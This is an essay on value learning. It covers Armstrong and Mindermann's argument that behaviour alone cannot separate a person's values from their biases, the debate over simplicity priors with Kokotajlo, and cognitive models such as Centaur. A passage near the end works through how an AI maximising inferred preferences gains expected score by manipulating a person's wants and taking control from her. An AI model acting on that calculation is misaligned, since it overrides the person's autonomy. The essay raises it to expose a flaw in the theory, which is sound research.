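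These results also assume that the noise in the person's choices is known. If a driver takes the river road on 73% of mornings, the Boltzmann formula implies that β (her degree of rationality) times the gap in reward between the two roads is 1, but it doesn't determine either number separately. She might be fairly consistent, with β at 1, and prefer the river road by one point, or erratic, with β at 0.1, and prefer it by ten points. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, notes that rescaling rewards can have the same observable effect as changing the amount of noise. A negative β would even allow the sign flip, since −1 times a gap of −1 is also 1. Researchers exclude negative values by assuming that people tend to choose what they like.

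They also assume that people know what their actions will lead to. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and mistaken beliefs can make behaviour hard to predict even when the goal is known. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI that chooses treatments to produce the best results for patients and has correctly learned the effects of each treatment. They construct two models of how the treatments work. Both match everything the AI has observed, but they favour different treatments for patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. An outside observer cannot tell which model the AI uses, and so cannot predict what it will choose for those patients.

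Giving the planner a little more freedom can bring back the full ambiguity. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models people who compare pairs of options and do not always think carefully. The log-odds of choosing A over B equal the person's attention times the difference in reward, plus a default, a leaning towards one option regardless of reward. Suppose people choose A 73% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 1. One explanation is that A is better by one point, attention is full (1) and there is no default. Another is that B is better by one point, attention is still 1, and the default favours A by 2, since 1 × (−1) + 2 = 1. The paper proves that suitable defaults make any reward function fit the data, and that neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger model can reveal which reward function is right.

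How much an observer can learn from the behaviour thus depends on what they assume about the person's mistakes. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the reward functions that fit the data under a given assumption the feasible set. One such assumption is that the person's score is at most t below the best possible. In the cake example, if t is 0, the only feasible reward functions are one in which she is indifferent and one in which she wants to do exactly what she does. If t is 2, the health and pleasure accounts are also feasible. If t is 4, all five reward functions are feasible.

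Lazzati and Metelli criticise the usual practice of picking an arbitrary member of the feasible set and treating it as the truth. They propose choosing the action with the smallest worst possible loss over the whole set, and using that loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the task. The loss is 0 for an AI that only has to imitate the woman with the cake. If the AI has to choose better than she does and t is 2, the loss is 2, and copying her is one way to keep it that low.

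## Whether preferring simpler explanations picks out the right values

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. An AI could apply this rule to the woman and her cake by considering every planner-reward pair compatible with her behaviour and adopting the one with the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would end up with the wrong values. They prove one half of the argument and give informal reasons for the other. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher trained in philosophy, objected that the informal reasons do not work.

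### How a simplicity prior usually helps

The result that behaviour fits any set of values resembles the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning, which show that no learning algorithm beats any other on average over all possible problems. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, trace these theorems to the assumption that every possible pattern is equally likely. Under that assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. A learner can do better than guessing if simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones, although the general improvement Lattimore and Hutter prove is very small.

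Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses probably has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record would reproduce it.

A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis whose shortest program has n bits a starting weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves the weight. If "the sky is always blue" takes 20 bits and "the sky is blue until tomorrow and then green" takes 35, the first hypothesis starts with 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times the weight of the second. Both fit the observations so far, so those observations don't change the ratio. No program can calculate the length of the shortest program, known as the Kolmogorov complexity, for every object,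 so practical methods can only approximate the prior.

The prior also comes with a guaranteed limit on prediction loss. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes a method that predicts a sequence by averaging over many hypotheses, weighted by their starting probabilities and their success so far. Its total loss, measured in bits, is never more than n bits above that of any hypothesis with a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A learner that gives the true rule a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ loses at most 100 bits more than if it had known the rule from the start, however long the sequence becomes. Sterkenburg criticises attempts to base Occam's razor on this method, and explains why no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. But *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) concludes that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning when the data are simple.

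All of this concerns prediction. Finding the woman's values requires using the simplicity prior to choose between planner-reward pairs that predict exactly the same behaviour.

### What Armstrong and Mindermann prove

A degenerate pair can be only a few lines longer than the shortest program that generates the person's policy. It has to specify what she would do in every situation, but it can include that program instead of listing her actions one by one.

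For example, anyone with a compatible pair can turn it into the greedy pair, in which she is perfectly rational. They apply the planner to the reward function to get the policy, then add two short pieces of code. One checks whether an action matches the policy, and the other finds the action with the highest score. Similar steps produce the other two degenerate pairs and the sign-flipped version of any pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if none of these four conversions adds more than c bits to the shortest description of any pair.

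By Proposition 7, the three degenerate pairs are among the simplest pairs compatible with the policy in such a language. This is because converting the shortest compatible pair into any of the three adds at most c bits, so each degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum.

Proposition 8 concerns the intended pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of her values and biases. Flipping its signs adds at most c bits to its length, and flipping them again restores the original, so the two versions differ in length by at most c bits.

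The proofs of these two propositions require a reasonable language, because the length of a description depends on the language. In a contrived language, the single symbol "0" could stand for the intended pair and every other pair could take millions of symbols. The lengths of descriptions in any two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but this constant can be as large as you like. Armstrong and Mindermann rule out contrived languages by asking for a value of c that people feel is low enough.

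Nobody has found a better way to say which languages are natural. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice one of the outstanding problems of the field, and suggests that it may be easier to argue for a natural way of encoding programs than for a natural machine to run them. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because no stable ranking exists. Requiring a short translator to and from some reference language would still leave someone to choose the reference language. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats this as less of a problem, since the constants stay small once everyone has agreed on a suitable machine.

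*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) sets out another answer that defenders of simplicity priors give in ordinary prediction. Different languages favour different hypotheses at first, but with enough data the resulting priors converge on the same predictions. This does not help with values, because two priors can lead to the same predictions about everything the woman will do but different conclusions about what she wants. If the language favours one compatible pair over another at the start, it will favour that pair by the same amount after a lifetime of observation.

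### Whether the intended pair is longer

The two propositions leave open whether the intended pair is among the shortest. If it were, a simplicity prior might still pick it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the intended pair's complexity is not close to the minimum (Conjecture 9). They do not prove this, and say that a formal definition of a reasonable pair would probably already solve the whole problem. They give three reasons to believe the conjecture.

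Human irrationality is more complicated than it feels. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. To describe this anchoring bias, the intended pair has to specify how strong it is, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is more susceptible to it. It must contain enough information to calculate how far the person falls short of her own best choice in every situation, whereas for the greedy pair that shortfall is always zero.

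They also argue that judgements about what is rational depend on who is judging, so someone who knows the whole policy would still have many choices to make. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate a standard axiom of rational choice, participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of survey questions can also change what people say they value.

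The remaining argument is that people have tried for thousands of years to give a simple account of human rationality and failed. Economists came closest with revealed preference, the theory that people want whatever they choose, but a person who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail.

In the published reviews from NIPS 2018 (the conference now called NeurIPS), the third reviewer focused on this weak point. The submitted draft included a theorem that the intended pair is longer. The theorem assumed that describing the policy together with certain information computed from the intended pair takes at least 5C bits more than describing the policy alone, where C is a constant that depends on the language. The reviewer called this a strong assumption that the draft did not justify, and thought the factor of 5 had been chosen to make the proof work. C might also be large, which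 would make the assumption very demanding and the result about degenerate pairs not very informative. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the score. In the published version, the claim is only a conjecture.

Armstrong later restated the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her behaviour, so nobody can deduce them from the behaviour alone. His example in *toy model of preference bias and extra information* is a bidder at a chocolate auction. She would pay €40 for her favourite kind and €30 for the other. Before each sale, the announcer mentions either 60 or 0, and describes the chocolate as sweet (milk) or sour (dark). She bids €50 for sweet chocolate after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For sour chocolate she bids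 €40 and €20. At least six accounts fit these bids:

| Favourite | What else she enjoys | Her biases |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | Naming a price near the number she heard | None |
| Milk | Nothing | Anchoring |
| Dark | Naming a price near the number she heard | The word "sweet" raises her bid and "sour" lowers it |
| Dark | Nothing | Anchoring, and the effect of the words |
| Dark | Naming a nearby price, and a pleasant description | None |
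| Dark | A pleasant description | Anchoring |

Singling out one of six equally likely accounts takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, more bits of information. An experimenter could let her choose the number herself, but Armstrong replies that the accounts without biases could be made to fit her choice by adding another source of enjoyment. This addition would look far-fetched only because we already assume a great deal about what people enjoy.

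The example shows that the bids don't determine the favourite. It is weaker as an argument about simplicity, because a simplicity prior doesn't assign the six accounts equal probability. If the true account were the shortest, the prior would give it the highest probability without any extra information.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo accepted the first half of the argument, that degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest way to generate the policy. But he pointed out that the intended pair might be that shortest way, a possibility he named the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. Degenerate pairs could then still be slightly longer than the intended one. If the hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the woman's policy contains her real planner and her real reward function, and applies the first to the second. To build a degenerate pair, you would need to add wrapping to that program,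 so a search that tried the shortest descriptions first would come to the intended pair before any degenerate one.

He thought that none of the three grounds counted for much against this hypothesis. The intended pair may be very complicated, but so is the policy, which comes from a messy brain in a varied world. What matters is whether some other way of generating the policy is shorter. A pair can also contain information that the policy lacks without being longer. Every program that generates the policy has features that cannot be read off the policy itself, but the shortest such program is by definition as short as any description of the policy can be. He also thought the long search for a simple account of rationality was weak evidence against one, since physicists have not finished their search for a simple account of physics either.

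Physics was his main example. A physical theory combines initial conditions with laws that produce everything that happens from them. Someone could instead propose that the initial conditions are an empty void and that a single law says "these events happen" and lists the events using the shortest program that generates the history of the universe. Or they could treat the entire history as the initial conditions and add laws that do nothing. Both theories are nearly as short as the shortest possible theory, just as degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest possible pair. The real laws and initial conditions are complicated, and physicists haven't found them all. If Armstrong and Mindermann's argument worked, it would also show that Occam's razor cannot find the laws of physics, which few philosophers of science would accept.

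Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict what happens, which corresponds to predicting the woman's policy. A physicist with unlimited ability and data would have nothing left to do, but an AI that knew her whole policy would still have to split it into values and biases. Kokotajlo replied that physicists need a split as well, because they ask what would have happened under different conditions. If the only law were "these events happen", publishing nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. Their discussion of the comparison ended with Armstrong's view that physics has a natural division into laws and initial conditions, and that human behaviour has no such division.

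A reader of the exchange gave a better reason to doubt the parallel. A law of physics applies to every falling apple and every orbiting moon, so the history of the universe contains a huge number of examples of what the law does with different starting points. A planner takes a whole reward function as its input and produces a policy. The observer sees only one policy and never sees the reward function. To learn the planner the way physicists learn a law, the observer would have to see the same planner at work on other reward functions.

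### The zipped files

The two men came closest to the real disagreement when Armstrong compared descriptions to compressed files. In his example, two files are compressed as far as possible. The first unpacks into a picture and a small blank image, and the second into the same picture and a large, detailed image. The second file must be bigger unless the picture determines the detailed image. The picture stands for the policy, the blank image for the trivial biases of a degenerate pair, and the detailed image for all the facts about when and how far the person goes wrong.

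Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove. If the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, the facts about bias require almost no information beyond the compressed policy, because the program that generates the policy already contains the real planner and reward function. Armstrong agreed that there might be a simple way to derive the biases from the policy. But he thought someone would have to show that it exists, and he took the failure to find one so far as evidence that it does not.

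The question is how many extra bits it takes to specify the biases, given the shortest program for the policy. Disagreement between judges bears on this more than Kokotajlo allowed. Suppose there are 20 independent cases in which reasonable people differ over whether a given habit is a mistake. That makes 2²⁰, or about a million, versions of the intended pair. There are only 2,047 programs of ten bits or fewer, so at most 2,047 of those versions can be specified with ten extra bits or fewer. If people's judgements vary that much, nearly everyone has an intended pair that the shortest program doesn't provide. One version could still be the shortest, but it might not be one that anyone would endorse. This argument fails if people would come to agree after reflection, and the studies of disagreement do not settle whether they would.

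### What a difference of ten bits is worth

Much of the argument depends on what counts as similar complexity. One reader defended Armstrong and Mindermann by supposing that many pairs are about as complex as the intended one. With N such pairs, the intended one would have only about a 1 in N chance of being the simplest. Kokotajlo replied that theories of similar complexity are not necessarily equally complex. He argued that the only way to reach a theory with a pointless twist is to start from the plain theory and add the twist, so a search for the simplest theory will find the plain one first.

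A simple calculation supports him on this point. Suppose flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes 10 extra bits to describe. The prior then favours the unflipped pair by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so observing more behaviour never changes these odds, and an AI that considered only these two pairs would give the unflipped one a probability of 99.9%. Proposition 8 is true here with c = 10, but Armstrong went too far in saying it shows that Occam's razor cannot distinguish the two. Even a wrapper of 40 typed characters, at 8 bits each, would change the odds by a factor of 2³²⁰, a 97-digit number.

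The same arithmetic can also count against the intended pair. In the table below, the shortest program for the policy has a million bits, the flip adds 10 bits and wrapping the greedy pair adds 50. One column assumes Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, and the other assumes the biases take another 300 bits to specify.

| Pair | Bits if the hypothesis is true | Bits if biases cost 300 more |
|---|---|---|
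| Intended | 1,000,000 | 1,000,300 |
| Intended, with signs flipped | 1,000,010 | 1,000,310 |
| Greedy | 1,000,050 | 1,000,050 |

If the hypothesis is true, the intended pair is 2⁵⁰ times as probable as the greedy pair, or about a million billion times. If the biases take 300 bits to describe, the greedy pair is 2²⁵⁰ times as probable as the intended pair, even though the intended pair is still 1,024 times as probable as its opposite. An AI that adopted the greedy pair would conclude that the woman always does what she wants, so it could only copy her. The million bits of policy and the 300-bit difference are both guesses, but the exact figures do not matter, because a difference of a few dozen bits in either direction is enough for near certainty.

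The 10-bit advantage doesn't always favour the correct pair, either. It assumes a language in which someone who seeks the best option is easier to describe than someone who seeks the worst. Programmers often write software that minimises a quantity, and in a language built for that purpose, the flipped pair could be shorter. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) has a similar problem. Its measure of how strongly a policy pursues a goal gives the same score to the worst possible policy for that goal as to the best. The paper notes that multiplying by the right sign could correct this, but that is an extra rule.

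The margin may also disappear when only some of a person's choices are in question. The health and pleasure accounts of the woman with the cake are sign flips of each other, but neither needs a double negative and neither is obviously shorter. A simplicity prior could therefore be enough to reject the claim that she hates everything she does, but not to determine whether she wants the cake.

### Other kinds of simplicity

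A prior can count how long a program takes to run as well as its length. This might seem to rule out the greedy pair, which is inefficient. In each situation, the greedy planner compares the scores of all available actions, and the reward function runs the whole policy to calculate each score. With 100 possible actions, the policy runs 100 times.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, so 100 runs instead of one add only about 6.6 bits. The other adds the running time itself, a much heavier penalty. Neither measure penalises the indifferent planner, because it never uses the reward function and takes no longer to run than the policy. To avoid the penalty for the greedy pair, they assume that a planner can read the code of the reward function it receives. It can then recognise that the code is just a wrapper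 around the policy, and run the policy once. They only sketch the proof, and like Proposition 7 it concerns the degenerate pairs, not the intended one. Kokotajlo could therefore accept it and still maintain that the intended pair might be the shortest and fastest.

He had his own reason to prefer a speed prior, which penalises programs that take a long time to run. A universe with simple laws might eventually produce beings who simulate ours and write a particular person's policy in the sky. The program "run that universe until the policy appears, then read it" would be very short but have nothing to do with the person's values. It would also take an enormous time to run, so a speed prior would give it very little weight. He was not sure that a speed prior would work in general.

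Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the prior should penalise only one half of the pair. This fails because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has one of the simplest planners. A rule that both halves must be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs. But one could divide all situations into two groups by some simple test, use the indifferent pair in one group and the greedy pair in the other, and meet the rule without coming any closer to the person's values. In the discussion with Kokotajlo, Armstrong said that he was not too worried about the three degenerate pairs, because two bits of information would exclude them. But others almost as bad would take their place, and excluding all of those would mean defining the intended pair by hand.

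*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a measure by Kosoy that does better against the degenerate pairs. It looks for a utility function that is much simpler than any policy that scores at least as well on it as the person's own policy. The reward function of the greedy pair fails because it is about as complex as the policy. The zero function fails because all policies score equally on it, including the simplest. If the person is at all competent, the opposite of what she wants also fails, because many simple policies would score better on it than hers does. But the measure credits people with the goals they are good at reaching, so someone who often gives in to temptation will look as if she wants to give in.

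Kokotajlo did not believe the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis himself and had argued only that the paper had not refuted it. He thought people do sometimes use simplicity to judge one another's motives. If a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, conspicuously and to ineffective causes, you could add an excuse for each of these facts. It is simpler to suppose that he wants others to think he cares, and many people would conclude that.

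But Kokotajlo expected that the simplest program behind a person's behaviour would have many components, rather than divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would have to argue about which components an AI should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on. In a short talk in 2020, Armstrong made a similar point about an agent whose design is completely known. A diagram of the design has one part for knowledge and another for preferences, and both feed into the choice of action. If someone erased the labels, the two parts could be swapped and the diagram would still make sense.

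## Whether every model of bias contains value judgements

If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, psychologists could trace every cause of a choice and would still have to decide whether to call it a mistake. Studying why people choose badly would therefore not be enough to restore the labels on Armstrong's diagram.

### Three ways to raise the price of chocolate

In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong compares three situations in which one detail changes what people will pay for chocolate. The first is the anchoring experiment, in which people whose social security numbers end in higher digits name higher prices. In the second, the seller is either ordinarily polite or very rude. In the third, the chocolate is either delicious or disgusting. Armstrong did not run the second and third as experiments, but few people would dispute his prediction that politeness and good taste raise the price.

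Almost everyone calls the effect of the digits a bias and the effect of the taste a preference. Armstrong points out that nobody argues that people really value naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. The effect of the seller's rudeness is harder to classify. Rudeness doesn't change the chocolate, but many people think it reasonable to buy elsewhere because of it.

Suppose a high number, a polite seller and a good taste each raise the price from €30 to €40. The three sets of prices are then identical. An observer who sorts them into a bias, a preference and a doubtful case must be relying on a view about which details a buyer has reason to care about. The general argument has four steps:

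1. A bias is a departure from what would serve a person's values.
2. Her behaviour and its causes do not show which of her choices are departures of this kind.
3. A model that labels some of her choices as mistakes has therefore assumed something about her values.
4. A more realistic psychological model describes her behaviour and its causes in more detail, so it cannot remove the assumption.

Theorem 1 establishes the part of step 2 about behaviour, but not the part about causes, which are most of what psychologists study.

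Armstrong and Mindermann compare their argument with Hume's, treating a person's behaviour as the "is" and her reward function as the "ought" that does not follow from it. The comparison is imperfect, because what a woman wants from a bar of chocolate seems to be a fact about her, and a fact that is hard to discover may still be discoverable. The gap between "is" and "ought" appears when an AI has to act for her. If the AI knows that she pays more for the chocolate after hearing a high number, it cannot infer from this whether it ought to protect her from high numbers or supply them.

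### Biases that seem to have nothing to do with values

Many biases look like errors of reasoning. People who judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller have made a mistake about probability, whatever their values. The hiker who imagines ten climbs and concludes that a peak is safe has underestimated a 1% risk, and we can tell this without knowing how much he values the view.

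Armstrong accepts that the word "bias" covers very different things, and he lists several in *What are biases, anyway?* (2021). Bounded rationality changes how someone works out the consequences of an action, and availability bias gives some information too much weight. Akrasia, or weakness of will, strengthens short-term wishes at the expense of long-term ones. A prejudice has the same form as a preference, but the person would rather be rid of it.

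Armstrong also explains why theorists sometimes need to define biases without mentioning preferences. Many define someone's real preferences as what remains once her biases are gone. For example, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, a well-known defence of policies that steer people towards better choices, defines preferences as the choices people would make with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and "no lack of self-control". If lacking self-control means failing to do what one really prefers, the definition is circular.

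So step 1 is too broad, because a researcher can use logic and evidence to identify errors of belief without knowing what anyone wants. This helps value learning in a limited way. The researcher can ask the hiker how dangerous the peak is, tell him the true figure and see whether he changes his mind. If he does, the false belief probably explained his choice. If he climbs anyway, he may accept the risk for the view, or he may not have taken in the figure, and the researcher must judge which. Step 1 still holds for temptation, prejudice and the effect of irrelevant numbers on a price, where the only standard is what serves the person.

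### What a very good predictor leaves open

Researchers now have models that predict people's choices across a wide range of experiments. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) assembled Psych-101, a data set of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They then further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion adjustable parameters, on this data. The resulting model, Centaur, can predict behaviour in any experiment that someone can describe in words.

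An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (2024), reports that the model predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also handled new cover stories, altered tasks and new domains. After the extra training, its internal activity corresponded more closely to human brain activity.

Training of this kind rewards a model for giving high probability to the choice each person made. Suppose a buyer pays €40 for chocolate once because she has just heard a high number, and once because the chocolate is better. Both payments are the same kind of training example. Centaur can learn to predict both, and its score would be the same whether or not the researchers regarded either payment as a mistake. Christiano raised this difficulty about a perfect predictor. An AI that bought chocolate for her by following Centaur's predictions would overpay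 whenever she would.

Some researchers doubt that Centaur tells psychologists much about how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a model that reproduces people's choices also shares the mechanisms behind them. Other methods produce models that a psychologist can read. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a method in which a language model writes cognitive models as program code. These models matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best models written by hand.

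A readable model would still leave the question open. For example, *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) used data from 55 people who repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Its method learns how each person simplifies each fact about the patients and then combines the simplified facts. The method predicted about 90% of the choices it had not been trained on, at least as many as any other method in the comparison. An ordinary weighted sum of the facts did almost as well, so accuracy alone barely distinguished between accounts of how people decide.

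The method did reveal rules that the weighted sum missed. One participant gave far more weight to the difference between no dependants and one than to the difference between one and two, and considered life years gained only for patients with no dependants. The participant may believe that all parents have an equal claim, or may have been saving effort by checking only whether there were any dependants. The learned rule is the same either way, but an AI that allocates kidneys for this participant should treat a father of one and a mother of four alike in the first case and favour the mother in the second.

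Cousins and colleagues also had to decide in advance what a sensible choice looks like. One of their axioms is that the order in which the two patients appear should not affect the decision. They call their axioms "somewhat prescriptive" because the axioms describe desirable features of a decision as well as common ones.

Someone could ask a language model whether the buyer overpaid. Language models are trained on a lot of text in which people discuss one another's mistakes, so the model would probably give the usual answer about the digits. But that answer is a prediction of what people would say, and basing an AI's goals on it means assuming that people are generally right about one another's mistakes.

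### Knowing what caused a choice

Armstrong and Mindermann consider people whom an AI can manipulate, mildly with advertisements or drastically with brain surgery. Suppose everyone agrees that an advertisement made a woman buy a certain juice. One account is that it changed what she wants, and she then bought the juice rationally. Another is that her wants stayed the same and the advertisement overrode her judgement. The advertisement is the cause in both accounts, and both predict the same purchases with and without it.

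Most people would decide between them by asking whether the advertisement informed the woman or tricked her, which means judging whether its influence was legitimate. Teachers and friends also change what people want, but few would call a love of music acquired at school a fault in reasoning.

The choice of account matters when an AI acts on it. Suppose the woman gets 0.6 of the best possible score when the AI leaves her alone. The AI could make her crave something it can easily supply, which would leave her score at 0.6 by her original wants but raise it to 1 by the new ones. If the AI gives a probability of 1% to the account on which the new craving counts, manipulation has an expected score of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.604, which is more than 0.6, so the AI manipulates her. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the incentive is stronger if she is irrational to begin with, because the AI can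 always gain by making her pursue her own goals perfectly. They write that an AI that served people's preferences as well as possible would "take control away from an irrational human". Preventing this requires the further assumption that people have an interest in running their own lives.

### Reading Alice's mind

Evidence from inside the head is more promising, because two programs can behave identically and still work differently. Armstrong's poker player with the full house, Alice (not the Alice who walked to the café), calls either to win the money or to lose it to her opponent, Bob. Armstrong argues in *Poker example* that questioning her might not help, because people often lie about attraction and about how they play poker. Her behaviour on other evenings could be ambiguous too. If she mainly wants Bob, she may have played hard earlier so that he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent.

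In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong supposes that Alice is a program and gives the observer its code. The program makes two estimates of her chance of winning. One assumes that Bob's cards are random. She cannot see 45 cards, which make 990 possible two-card hands, and only the two remaining tens beat her, so this estimate is 99.9%. The other is based on Bob's behaviour. He looks very confident, so it might be 30%. The program may rely on either estimate, and it may call when that estimate is above one half or when it is below.

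| Estimate the program uses | When it calls | What Alice does | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, 99.9% | Above one half | Calls | She wants the money and expects to win |
| Bob's manner, 30% | Below one half | Calls | She wants to lose and expects to |
| Cards, 99.9% | Below one half | Folds | She wants to lose and fears that she would win |
| Bob's manner, 30% | Above one half | Folds | She wants the money and expects to lose |

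The code distinguishes the top two rows only if the second estimate is what its name suggests. The code itself contains only a number that falls when Bob looks confident. Suppose Alice regards him as a habitual bluffer, so that the number stands for the chance that *he* has the better hand. When he looks confident, the number falls to 30%, and she calls because she expects to win. With the same code, the program in the second row is now trying to win the money.

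Armstrong thinks that enough detail can settle what such a number stands for. If it rises both after hands where Bob turns out to have had weak cards and when Alice's own cards are better, it is hard to interpret as anything except her chance of winning. Brain scans could provide similar evidence about people by showing how the brain handles particular concepts. Gathering this evidence is ordinary empirical work, and it makes the second step of the argument less secure for causes than for behaviour.

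However, a programmer who set out to make Alice win, but typed "below" where he meant "above", would produce exactly the program that seems to want to lose. Armstrong's example of this kind comes from Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to a word on the table. Bob says "aquatic" and means "dolphin", but Alice's model of how he associates words leads her to guess "New York". Her model gets worse each time she learns the answer, so she might be trying to lose. Armstrong would say that she is trying and failing to understand Bob if the faulty part belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she deals with him. That is a sensible way to tell failure from sabotage, but it is a rule for interpreting Alice that her program does not contain.

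Armstrong makes the rule explicit for the chocolate in *Anchoring vs Taste* (2019). An agent watches a film clip and then says what it would pay for a bar. In one clip, someone spins a wheel that stops at £0.01 or £100. In the other, someone bites into the bar and reveals whether it contains nuts. The agent offers £1 after the low number or the bar without nuts, and £3 after the high number or the bar with nuts. One part of the agent works out which facts matter and sends them to a second part, which sets the price. The second part has also seen the film, so the film can affect the price directly.

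In an agent built like a human, the first part passes on information about the nuts but not the wheel. In a second agent that behaves identically, the first part passes on information about the wheel but not the nuts. Armstrong then adds the assumption that facts the first part does not pass on have no bearing on what the agent values. Under this assumption, the human-like agent likes nuts and is biased by the wheel, whereas the other agent likes high numbers and is biased by nuts. The observer needs both the internal structure and the assumption to reach these conclusions. The assumption is open to dispute, since someone might love a house because it smells like her grandmother's without ever having noticed the smell.

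Some philosophers are more sceptical about finding goals inside a system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse heading for a piece of cheese, which might want that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. They see no general way to tell a goal from a more specific version of it, whether researchers watch the mouse or probe its internal states. They conclude that researchers cannot measure goal-directedness objectively, and that their measures capture only how well a formal model fits the system. The same doubt applies to Alice. The goal of the program in the top row may be to get the money or to beat Bob, and its code does not distinguish the two as long as the same actions achieve both.

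### Whose goals resource rationality assumes

Instead of listing biases one by one, a researcher could try to derive them. On the theory called resource rationality, people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and many apparent errors are the price of thinking less. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give several examples. Habits spare people the cost of planning, and people share false information partly because checking takes attention. In its usual form, the theory says that a person uses the way of deciding, h, that maximises:

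E[U(outcome of h)] − cost(h)

U is the person's utility function, E is the average over what might happen, and the cost covers the time and effort of deciding. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that assuming people are resource-rational, unlike preferring simplicity, may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found. The assumption excludes the sign flip, because a person who used her limited attention to bring about what she hates would not be resource-rational. Researchers would also not have to rely on a list of known biases, which might omit important ones.

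The formula contains U, however, so the researcher has to say whose goals U stands for. If it stands for the person's own goals, the theory assumes that she spends the right amount of thought on pursuing them. Suppose a shopper takes the first jar of jam she sees. Comparing the jars would take five minutes and, on average, find one that she would value 1 point more. The theory implies that five minutes of her time are worth at least 1 point. If they are worth only half a point, she would have been better off comparing the jars, but the theory rules this out before anyone observes her. A researcher could estimate the value of her time from some other decision, such as whether she drives across town for a discount, but would then be assuming that she got that decision right.

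Some researchers judge biases by the goals of evolution. By that standard, a bias might be a good use of limited computation in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that working this out would be extremely difficult, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. A taste for sugar served people well when food was scarce, so by evolution's goals the woman who buys doughnuts at lunch has made no mistake, though she might think she has.

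Zhi-Xuan and colleagues openly say that resource rationality has a "*normative* appeal" because it tries to make sense of people as rational creatures while allowing them to make mistakes. It gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought, and it links their preferences to what they would do if they were more thoughtful and better informed. For the woman who refuses cake at noon and eats it at night, this favours health if she hesitates at noon and reaches for the cake at night without thinking. But if she spends the morning worrying about what her colleagues will say, her long deliberation may itself be the inhibition. Giving more weight to longer thought is reasonable, but it is a judgement about which of her choices should count.

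### How people interpret one another

People interpret each other's behaviour every day without any theory. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong gives examples almost nobody would dispute. Someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you. Drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. A close friend who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you.

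Armstrong's explanation is that people judge others with much the same mental machinery they use to judge themselves. Humans largely share a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others, so their judgements of a person agree far more often than chance would allow, and that person usually agrees too. This is why the agent that likes high numbers and is biased by nuts seems ridiculous as a human, even though such an agent is possible. He turns this into an assumption that an AI could use, namely that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality carries information about them.

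Armstrong thinks the ease with which people read each other supports his argument, because it shows how much they already assume about one another. He describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because an AI could take these assumptions from people instead of deriving them from first principles.

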